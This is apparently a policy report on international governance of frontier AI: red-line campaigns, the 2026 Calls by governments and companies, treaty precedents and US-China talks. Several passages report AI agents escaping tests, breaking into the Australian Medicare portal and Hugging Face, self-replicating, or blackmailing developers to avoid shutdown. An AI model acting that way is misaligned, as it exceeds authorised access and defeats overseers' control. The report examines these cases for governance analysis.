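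They have stayed this time partly because the main producers are taking part. A treaty without the United States and Russia would leave most of the dangerous weapons uncovered, as the nuclear ban does. That is a good reason to wait if the producers might eventually agree to something. After 13 years, though, it looks more likely that they take part mainly to prevent a treaty, at least in the case of Russia, which campaigners blame for much of the obstruction.

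| Treaty or talks | Who could stop it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Any of 44 named states, by not ratifying | Not in force, but no state held a test explosion in 2025 |
| Nuclear ban, 2017 | No single state | In force, without any nuclear-armed member |
| Autonomous weapons, talks since 2014 | Any party to the convention | No rules; talks continue until 2028 |

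The test ban has arguably done the most to change the behaviour of nuclear-armed states, although it never took effect. The United States, Russia and China helped to write it and signed it, and none of them has openly held a test explosion since. Stopping was fairly easy for them because they had already carried out many tests and could study their warheads in other ways. Even so, they have ignored the nuclear ban treaty, which is in force but which they did not help to write. This gives states without frontier AI a reason to keep the United States and China involved in talks on AI thresholds for as long as those talks are genuine.

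### What carries over to AI

A majority in the General Assembly could open negotiations on catastrophic AI thresholds next year without American or Chinese consent. The nuclear ban treaty took less than seven months from mandate to finished text, so a threat to leave a blocked forum is credible and might by itself make a developer state more flexible. Governments could also use the method of the Oslo conference and ask whether any country's hospitals could cope with an engineered pandemic, or how long a city could manage without electricity after a cyberattack. Public health officials and grid engineers can answer these questions without a company's secret test results or an agreed probability of disaster.

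The coalition would be harder to hold together. Most supporters of the nuclear ban did not want nuclear weapons, so they gave up little by prohibiting them. Many of the same governments do want advanced AI. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, recalled on the podcast Global Dispatches that developing countries asked at the time whether "safety" was a way to deny them access. They suspected another non-proliferation treaty, under which a few countries keep a technology and the others promise to do without it. She now sees more agreement that AI safety needs discussion. But an AI treaty that offered poorer countries only restrictions would probably lose the support of many governments that voted for the nuclear ban.

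A treaty without the developer states could have more practical effect on AI than the nuclear ban has had on warheads. Malawi's joining the ban did not weaken the American missile force, which does not depend on foreign customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies that sell abroad. They would lose revenue if a large group of states prohibited the sale or use of models whose developers ignored a common threshold, and prohibited assistance to those developers as the nuclear ban does. How much they lost would depend on which states joined. The nuclear-armed states most needed the cooperation of their allies, the umbrella states, and those allies stayed out of the ban. Wealthy customers and suppliers of the American AI companies, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, are also American allies and might stay out of an AI treaty too.

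Even a ban in a large market would not cover systems that a developer never sells, like the agent in the Australian Medicare portal. A developer could keep a dangerous model for its own research or for its government's armed forces, which would make the model more like an arsenal.

The lack of inspection would also be a greater handicap for an AI treaty. The nuclear ban gives its members no right to enter an American or Russian base, but independent researchers can still estimate the arsenals, partly because silos, submarines and bombers are large and hard to hide. Outsiders have no similar way to measure a model's dangerous abilities. A member state could require companies to give its inspectors access to a model before selling it there, which no country can do with foreign warheads. But it would learn only about the models that companies chose to sell there.

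The form of a ban is also poorly suited to a threshold. "Never possess a nuclear weapon" means the same in 2026 as in 2017, whereas a capability threshold depends on tests, safeguards and an understanding of the danger that change from year to year. If an AI treaty with 75 members copied the nuclear ban's amendment rules, changing a threshold would take 50 votes and then 38 ratifications, and the change would apply only to states that had ratified it. The nuclear ban took more than three years to collect its first 50 ratifications, while Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold after a few months. A treaty could avoid the delay by fixing the procedure and letting a technical body set the figures, but the members would then have to agree on who sits on that body.

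A flat ban works better where the forbidden act is easy to describe and unlikely to change. At the review conference in New York, Austria, Mexico and ICAN hosted a discussion of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, and the Arms Control Association asked that a human remain part of any decision to use them. A treaty that barred governments from letting a machine make that decision would not need an amendment each time a company released a better model.

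## The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, more than 200 former politicians, scientists and other public figures asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a list of things that AI must never do. That deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement, and no government appears to have formally proposed a text that sets red lines. Many of the organisers' examples would also be hard to apply. The line on nuclear weapons is fairly clear, but compliance would be nearly impossible to check. The line on biological weapons is vague, though it is easier to test.

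### What the signatories asked for

The journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, at a UN meeting for the organisation's 80th anniversary. The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make the lines operational, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the same date. They wanted the agreement to build on companies' voluntary commitments and hold every advanced developer to "shared thresholds". Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a lead organiser, argued that countries that cannot yet agree on what to do with AI must at least agree on what it must never do (HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025)).

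Segerie runs the French Center for AI Safety, which organised the Call with the nonprofit The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The first signatories included 70 organisations, according to the launch statement, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). By July 2026, more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations had signed.

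The former leaders include Mary Robinson of Ireland, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Francisco Sagasti of Peru. The scientists include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Some employees of companies that the red lines would bind signed as individuals, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed as an organisation, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not.

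The campaign's website lists the posts of about 65 signatories, none of whom is a serving head of government or minister. Those in public office are mostly legislators, such as two members of the European Parliament and the Californian state senator Scott Wiener. Most of the 65 work in Europe or North America. Four work in Beijing and three held high office in Latin America, but none lists a post in India. Organisations from India, Bangladesh, Nepal and the Gambia also signed, but the list is weak evidence of what non-developer states want because few of the signatories it names come from the countries with the least say.

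### The organisers' examples

The organisers offer ten examples of red lines. Some restrict how people may use AI, and others restrict what an AI system may do, even if its user tells it to. For half of them, the organisers cite a precedent:

| Prohibition | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Letting AI launch nuclear weapons or take critical command decisions | The American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans must stay in control |
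| Using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring | A 2021 recommendation by all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency |
| Deploying AI that facilitates the development of weapons of mass destruction | The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions |
| Developing or deploying AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation | A 2024 statement by leading scientists in Beijing |
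| Developing AI that nobody can switch off immediately after losing control of it | Guidelines that experts and civil society groups endorsed in 2018 |

The other five cover weapons that kill without meaningful human control, AI that poses as a human, the sexual abuse or manipulation of children, superhuman persuasion of large populations, and the uncontrolled release of agents that can attack critical infrastructure. The campaign does not formally endorse any of the ten and leaves the final wording to talks between scientists and diplomats.

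The organisers also describe the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as early versions of red lines. That is only partly right, because a red line allows no exceptions, while OpenAI's framework permits it to release a model at the "High" level once it has added safeguards.

### Whether anyone could tell that a line had been crossed

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website that supports the campaign, suggests defining each red line with two boundaries, one around conduct that is definitely acceptable and one around conduct that is definitely not, and using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. A prohibition on "power-seeking", for example, is hard to define this way because a system that acquires more computing power to finish a harmless task has also gained power.

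Self-replication looks easier to test for, since copying consists of identifiable actions. A model crosses the line if it moves its own weights to another computer and starts running there without permission, and testers can give it the opportunity to do so in a sealed environment. But the organisers' wording covers any system *capable* of replicating, and that depends partly on how well the company guards the weights. The same model could therefore be legal at one company and illegal at another with weaker security.

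The phrase "significantly improving themselves" is vaguer. An engineer who tells an agent to improve a model overnight has arguably authorised whatever it does. It is also hard to measure how much AI contributes to its own development. Even METR could say only that Anthropic had plausibly met its own threshold for automated research.

The developer would usually be the first to learn that a model had copied itself, and a foreign government would depend on the developer to report it. The developer might not find out quickly. OpenAI, for example, took 54 days to record that its agent had entered the Australian Medicare portal.

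Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, described a simpler line in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, quotes him as calling AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. Outsiders can sometimes observe an escape. OpenAI's agents had already escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face in July, but no international body had the authority to declare that they had crossed a line or to order a halt.

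A computer that can launch a nuclear missile without a human decision plainly violates the nuclear red line. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres likewise says that the decision to use nuclear weapons "must rest with human beings alone". The organisers' wording also covers "critical command-and-control decisions", where it is less clear what counts as a violation. For example, software might detect incoming missiles, recommend a response and leave a president a few minutes to approve it. The president would still make the decision, but with little chance to question the recommendation.

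Outsiders could hardly check compliance with this red line. Nuclear-armed states keep their command systems secret, and satellites cannot detect software changes. In practice, each of the nine nuclear-armed governments would judge its own compliance. They may well comply anyway, since few leaders would want to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but countries such as Mexico and Malawi would have to trust them.

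The word "facilitates" is hard to apply to biological weapons because explaining how viruses infect cells helps medical students but also slightly helps terrorists. The OECD essay narrows the line to "detailed, actionable assistance" for unauthorised users, but someone would still have to decide who is authorised, and vaccine researchers need some of the same information. A strict reading would also go well beyond current company policy. Anthropic requires safeguards for a model that crosses its CB-1 threshold for known weapons, as Claude Mythos Preview likely did, whereas the organisers' example would prohibit deploying such a model.

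Independent specialists could test a model for this by trying to get dangerous help from it and having other specialists grade the answers. They could prove that a model had failed, but not that it was safe. As the essay points out, people find jailbreaks by deliberately searching for them, so a low error rate on ordinary questions offers little reassurance. It is also unclear who would judge the results. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has inspectors and reported in March 2026 on how AI might be misused in its field, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent body.

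The essay argues that developers probably cannot prove that today's language models will stay within a red line, because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough. It concludes that developers should bear the burden of proof anyway, just as nuclear plant operators must show that the probability of failure is extremely low before they may start. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, where they argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Both views could be right, because an inspector can confirm that a company ran the required tests and secured the model's weights without knowing what the model will do for every user.

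If regulators required the proof the essay calls for and no current model could meet that standard, the red lines would amount to a ban on the most capable systems.

### Bans on building

Other campaigners ask for such a ban openly. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it. Hinton and Bengio signed both this statement and the Global Call.

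Under a red line on behaviour, a company can build a system of any power as long as the system never does certain things. A ban on building applies before there is a system to test. The ban is easier to check in one respect, because inspectors could look for very large training runs instead of predicting how a finished model will behave. But the world would also lose any good the system might have done. A country therefore has reason to prefer red lines if it expects large gains from AI, and might otherwise prefer the ban.

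Two of the Global Call's examples, on self-replication and on systems that nobody can switch off, also prohibit development, so the distinction is imperfect.

Appeals to limit AI development continued in 2026. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. In October, with support from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, a group of online video creators asked their followers to sign a call for international agreements to slow AI development worldwide.

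### The American response

Two days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He also rejected global governance of AI in general, but did not mention the Call. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, noted a change of tone from earlier US statements.

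Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, repeated the rejection in February, arguing that bureaucracy and central control would hold back adoption and that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people. The argument for local governance is reasonable for AI in schools or clinics, where countries want different things, but it is a poor one for engineered pandemics, because local rules cannot keep them out.

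The campaign's website nevertheless lists US Vice President Vance among the political leaders who have "voiced support for binding international guardrails". This is hard to reconcile with what Kratsios said, which is a reason to treat the organisers' account of their progress with some caution. Their point that the United States and China have already agreed on human control of nuclear weapons is better supported. Washington evidently accepts some limits when it negotiates them directly with Beijing, but other countries have no part in those talks.

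### Vagueness, enforcement and mandate

The Call does not define any red lines, which made it easier to sign. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for instance, signed although he could not fully endorse its claim that AI could "soon" far surpass human abilities and disagreed about what current models are doing (Marcus, in *AI red lines*). The organisers reply that definitions should come from negotiations, and that they have begun preparing these. They held six workshops in five countries within six months, and report that the same six areas of concern came up independently at each, including loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. That is some progress, but people who attend a workshop on red lines presumably already favour them. It is also much easier to agree that biological weapons are a concern than to agree on how much help from a model is too much.

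The signatories demand enforcement but don't say who would provide it. On their website, the organisers propose three layers: a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international technical body that checks compliance. They cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. It is a good precedent for verification, but the United States and Russia had joined that treaty and declared their stockpiles. Inspectors can also count barrels of nerve agent, but they would have to test a model to find its dangerous abilities. The organisers also cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as proof that middle powers can write binding rules without the great powers, though no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

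The signatories also have no authority to commit any state. Santos is no longer president of Colombia, and Pachocki cannot sign a treaty on behalf of OpenAI or the United States. The organisers call their campaign "civil society-led". They say they have engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries and that representatives of Brazil, India, Japan and others have attended their workshops, but attendance does not commit a government to anything. Campaigners against nuclear weapons also lacked the authority to commit states, but they helped to bring about a treaty once governments such as Austria and Mexico took up the cause.

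### The end-2026 deadline

The signatories demanded an enforced agreement by the end of 2026, but even if the organisers' own timetable had been met, treaty negotiations would only have begun by then. Under that timetable, governments might endorse initial red lines at the India summit in February 2026 and define them at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. A General Assembly resolution or a group of ministers would then open negotiations by the end of the year.

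In its account of its progress, the campaign mentions a workshop in Delhi during the India summit but no endorsement by governments. That same month, only 35 of the 85 countries at a conference on military AI in Spain signed non-binding principles, and the United States and China did not sign (Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*). In Geneva, Guterres was still asking for "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" (Khaleej Times' *World must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future, warns UN chief* (2026)). In September, 22 political leaders called for stronger oversight of frontier AI but did not specify thresholds (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)).

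Governments have come closest to setting a red line on autonomous weapons, where seven states formally proposed negotiations but failed to get them in November. The only general text on AI governance that divided UN members that month came from Russia, and its reported contents include no red lines. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the draft resolution opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for developing nations to have wider access, and excludes military uses, which would leave out the nuclear red line.

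A General Assembly committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Sputnik reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47. The United States and the European Union objected. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) lists Brazil, India and China among the supporters, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. Even if it passes, it will not open the negotiations the organisers wanted.

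On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. He wants them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A framework that took the full year would come almost eleven months after the Call's deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

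## The 2026 calls by governments for control of frontier AI

On 21 September 2026, a year after the Global Call, 22 serving leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission made a similar appeal. They asked UN members to explore an institution that would bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. This is probably the most direct claim to a say over the thresholds that governments without frontier AI have made, but it is weak because the leaders did not say who would set the thresholds or what the assembled states could do. In November France followed with a declaration that OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. The United States signed neither text at its launch, and in the week of the September appeal it agreed to bilateral talks with China on AI risks.

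### The three demands

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the appeal at UN headquarters in New York. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) fits on one page. It mentions recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and entered real computer systems, and then makes three demands:

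1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

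The leaders demanded "mandatory" tests from companies but did not ask for a law. Only a law could make the tests mandatory in the usual sense, since a company can drop a test that it has imposed on itself. It is unclear whether testing before "deployment" would cover a model that a company uses only internally, like the OpenAI agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed the Call about two days after his office learned of that breach and two days before he announced it. OpenAI knew of the breach for 29 days before it told Services Australia, so shared reporting might have helped Albanese if it had come with a deadline. But the Call sets no deadline and does not specify which governments would see the reports.

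The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out that the leaders did not ask for a slowdown, although the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for one earlier that month. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, justified signing with a short version of the externality argument, that the risks cross borders and effective safeguards therefore require international cooperation.

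### What the third demand leaves open

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison suggests an agency with inspectors, much more than the Call provides. Hindustan Times (2026) notes that governments would still have to negotiate which thresholds trigger intervention.

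The most basic question left open is whose thresholds count. Suppose the institution had existed on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic declared its threshold for automated research met. If companies' own thresholds count, the world's governments would have had to meet over a criterion Anthropic wrote and a finding it made. Anthropic could also have prevented the meeting by rewriting the threshold beforehand, as it rewrote CB-2 in May. This arrangement would reward vague thresholds, because a company that published a strict one and admitted crossing it would face questions from foreign ministers, while a company with a vague one might never have to.

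The institution could instead set thresholds itself, as part of its power to "set standards". Its members would then have to agree on how much danger is too much, which they have never done for AI. They could avoid some of that argument by basing the thresholds on the computing power used to train a model, as European and Chinese rules do. But this would probably lead to meetings about many harmless models and miss a dangerous one trained with less computing power.

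Someone also has to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. The institution is supposed to "enable" verification, which is weaker than carrying it out, so testing might fall to national AI safety institutes or to the developers. A government would have little reason to report its own leading company to other countries. Even honest evaluators can disagree, as they did over Anthropic's research threshold.

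On a literal reading, states meet only after a model has crossed the threshold, when its developer may have been using it internally for weeks. That could be too late for a system that escapes during training, though soon enough for a model whose main danger is misuse by customers, provided that its release waits for the meeting. Governments could fix this by setting the threshold below the dangerous level.

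The Call gives the states no powers once they have met. They could presumably question the developer's government and object. The International Law Commission's articles go further than such consultation by sometimes requiring a pause during talks. Still, a right to a meeting would improve on the present, when a foreign government might learn of a crossed threshold from a filing with American securities regulators. The states could also use the meeting to coordinate their own measures, such as restricting access to their markets.

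These gaps may be deliberate. Leaders as different as Friedrich Merz of Germany and William Ruto of Kenya could agree to "explore" an institution without first agreeing on its powers. According to the Emirati state news agency WAM (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call the same day and repeated its third demand almost word for word.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that this approach is too slow because a global agreement would take years to negotiate. He says politicians are losing control of the companies rather than of a technology. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

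Spielkamp is right that enforcement could start sooner, and earlier enforcement might have made OpenAI supervise its agents more carefully. But his proposal would be of limited use to most countries without frontier AI. Kenya, for example, would depend on prosecutors in Brussels and Washington, who answer to their own voters. Fines also deter a company only up to what it is worth, which is far less than the damage from a pandemic. Governments could enforce existing laws while pursuing the controls they called for, and von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission, already has a law to enforce.

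### Who signed

The Finnish press release, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), describes the first signatories as coming from around the world. That is true, but not evenly:

| Region | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, and the European Commission |
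| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates |
| Elsewhere | Australia, Canada, Singapore |

Eleven of the 20 countries are European, and none is in Latin America or the Caribbean. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, Japan and South Korea are also missing, so the 20 countries together have about 6% of the world's population. Hindustan Times reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list.

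Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the signatories as arguably all middle powers. The label fits Canada and Türkiye better than Iceland or Moldova. Chatham House also notes that the signatories include non-democracies such as Singapore and the UAE. Their inclusion matters little here, because the governments are objecting to a danger rather than accepting one on their people's behalf.

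The list includes several of America's military allies. Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway have all stayed out of the nuclear ban treaty, but they signed the Call, which would ultimately put American companies under international scrutiny. They may have found this easier because the Call requires nothing of the United States yet. It is hard to predict whether they would still support the proposal if it included inspectors and deadlines.

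The UN's technology envoy counted 32 states supporting the Call by 20 November, up from 20 at its launch only two months earlier. That was about a sixth of the UN's membership, so the Call's supporters could not yet expect to win a vote on an institution. Austria's Humanitarian Pledge on nuclear weapons, which also gathered endorsements one at a time, had more than 120 before the General Assembly opened negotiations.

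Governments that did not sign also paid attention to AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 statements in that month's UN debate mentioned AI, up from five in the debate four years earlier. But many speakers cared at least as much about access as about danger. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) found that governments asked for a greater role in writing the rules and for safety measures that do not deepen existing divides. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a "Global AI Hub" so that no country would miss out on the basic benefits.

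Pakistan supported slowing frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". That is a reasonable condition, and the Call partly meets it by asking for stronger oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. It does not explain how to achieve both. Türkiye wanted more than the Call offers. Its foreign minister signed it, and the next day President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan asked for a UN convention on AI.

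In late November, participants at the Bridgetown summit in Barbados urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua. The initiative was presumably the Finnish-Norwegian Call.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France held a meeting on 9 November, mostly by video, with about 50 politicians, executives and researchers. It produced a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which lists the September Call among the efforts it builds on. The main difference between the two texts is that governments and companies made commitments themselves in Paris, whereas leaders in September mainly asked others to act.

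ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) summarises what they promised:

- Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It will cover cyberattacks, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers, and loss of control.
- They will publish the results that are not sensitive in a standard format, in one public repository.
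- They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.
- Developers will disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and set up ways to shut the models down.
- Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

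The public repository could be the most useful of these for non-developer states. A health ministry in Malawi could read the same test results as one in France and compare companies on the same measures. But results on biological weapons are likely to count as sensitive, so the repository may contain the least information about the areas where a catastrophe is most plausible.

The promise on liability goes beyond what small island states obtained at the 2015 climate conference, but governments promised only to clarify the rules. One of their stated aims is legal certainty for companies, and a clear rule could limit victims' compensation as easily as guarantee it.

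Under the Paris Call, a developer has to be able to shut down a model, but the text sets no shared level of danger at which the developer must do so. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French Center for AI Safety, one of the organisers of the 2025 Global Call, thinks the declaration "lacks teeth". Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) also found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement. The September Call is more ambitious on thresholds, because it at least connects them to an international response.

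| | Call for Control (September) | Paris Call (November) |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission | Six countries and ten companies, with research and civil society groups |
| Thresholds | Would trigger a meeting of states; none specified | No shared risk limits |
| International body | Explore a new institution | Use an existing network for AI evaluation; study a mechanism for incidents |
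| Liability across borders | Not covered | Governments promise to clarify it |

The six countries were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All are rich, and all but France had signed in September. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but were not among the first signatories. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states may take different approaches to monitoring models. The participants listed in dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* include no official EU representative, although the EU makes the binding rules for three of the six states. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to dpa-AFX.

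Of the ten companies that signed the Paris Call, only OpenAI and Anthropic clearly build general-purpose models at the frontier. The others are Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign. According to ABC Color, the French presidency claimed that companies had made such commitments to an international response for the first time. This overstates how new the commitments were, since the Paris Call cites the companies' Seoul commitments of 2024.

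### The American and Chinese answers

Two days after the launch of the September Call, the UN Security Council discussed frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation calls this the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency, argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge in cyber, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. That argument would make frontier AI a matter of international peace and security, and so within the Council's powers.

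The UN Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China, the two main developer states, can each veto them. The Council could therefore impose a threshold on Malawi or Norway without their agreement, but not on the United States or China.

Michael Kratsios, the American science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His position had softened slightly, if at all, since his February speech in New Delhi. He still rejected shared authority but accepted that governments would talk.

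Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, had made a similar distinction in June. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that the administration opposes working with international bodies on AI frameworks but is talking to allies about joint responses to certain security threats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's part in the Paris meeting fits this pattern, because he joined the discussion but his government did not sign. An ally such as Canada might therefore receive American warnings and a hearing, but it would get no vote, and a country outside Washington's alliances could expect less.

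China took the opposite position at the Council. Its government has favoured an international body since at least July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and in November 2026 it voted for Russia's draft resolution against the monopolisation of AI. This makes it a more natural partner for countries that want access to the technology. But neither step shows that Beijing would accept foreign authority over its own companies, or obliges it to let outsiders test a Chinese model. China signed neither the September Call nor the Paris Call when they opened. Beijing can also support global governance at little risk to itself as long as Washington blocks it.

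### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials met on 20 September, the day before the launch of the Call, and pledged further talks on AI safety. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September. The next exchange was due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the Chinese statement calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

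Other countries have good reasons to welcome this. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and no limit would work if either government ignored it. A warning about a runaway agent could also stop one of them from mistaking an accident for an attack. The nuclear test ban suggests that a rule the great powers helped write can influence their behaviour more than one they stayed out of.

Yet the two governments would still be deciding mainly for themselves. In the simple model of the externality argument, a developer's state that bears a fifth of the harm permits a risk level of 84, while the best level for the world is 20. Suppose the second state bears another fifth and the two decide together, with the same benefits as before. Each step then harms them by 0.4 × 80 = 32, so they stop where the benefit of another step, 100 − x, equals 32, at x = 68. Cooperation lowers the risk but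 leaves most of the gap, because 60% of the harm still falls on other countries. In reality the two might do better, since an agreement would also reduce the pressure to race.

The incident channel has a similar limit. OpenAI's American agent entered an Australian portal, so a warning from Washington to Beijing would not have helped Services Australia. If American and Chinese officials agreed to pass on reports that concern a third country, the channel could help other countries with little extra effort. Neither government has announced such a commitment.

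The Center on International Cooperation sees coalitions of like-minded states, the US–China deal and UN processes open to all states as separate efforts that might eventually converge. So far, there is little sign of the first two doing so. The Paris Call lists the Security Council meeting and the September Call among its foundations but omits the US–China dialogue, which the two countries had announced more than six weeks earlier. For now, nearly all other countries have no part in that dialogue, even if it makes them safer.

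The tracks may next have a chance to join at the G20. Britain holds its presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants AI at the forefront of the discussions. The United States and China are both members, as are India, Brazil and South Africa. Malawi would have a seat only through the African Union, and Barbados would have none.

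## The Global South at the AI summits, from Bletchley to Bridgetown

In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union promised at a summit in Seoul to work together on thresholds for severe AI risks. India, Kenya and Nigeria signed, so several Global South governments had a formal part in the work. It has not produced a shared threshold. Later summits dealt mostly with access to AI, which many of these governments care about more. At the latest summit, in Barbados in November 2026, the Barbadian prime minister wanted compensation for damage and a way to switch models off, but apparently nobody claimed a say over the thresholds.

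### The Seoul promise

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the ministers committed to agreeing on the points at which a model's risks would be severe without appropriate safeguards. Dawn's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at summit* gives two of their examples: AI that helps terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight. Britain, which co-hosted the summit with South Korea, expected proposals "over the coming months", according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

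At the same summit, 16 companies promised to define when such risks would be intolerable. This division of labour was odd, because the governments took on the more technical question of how severe a risk is and left the companies to judge how much risk to tolerate. The companies could still have made that judgment even if the ministers had kept their promise.

The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), as published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda as signatories from the Global South. China and Brazil signed the declaration of the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, but did not sign the Seoul statement. No Caribbean country or small Pacific island country signed it either.

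The Global South countries that signed the ministers' statement did not sign the more senior leaders' declaration, whose ten national signatories were all rich. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, records that these ten countries and the EU signed the declaration on the first day, and that the ministers signed their statement on the second.

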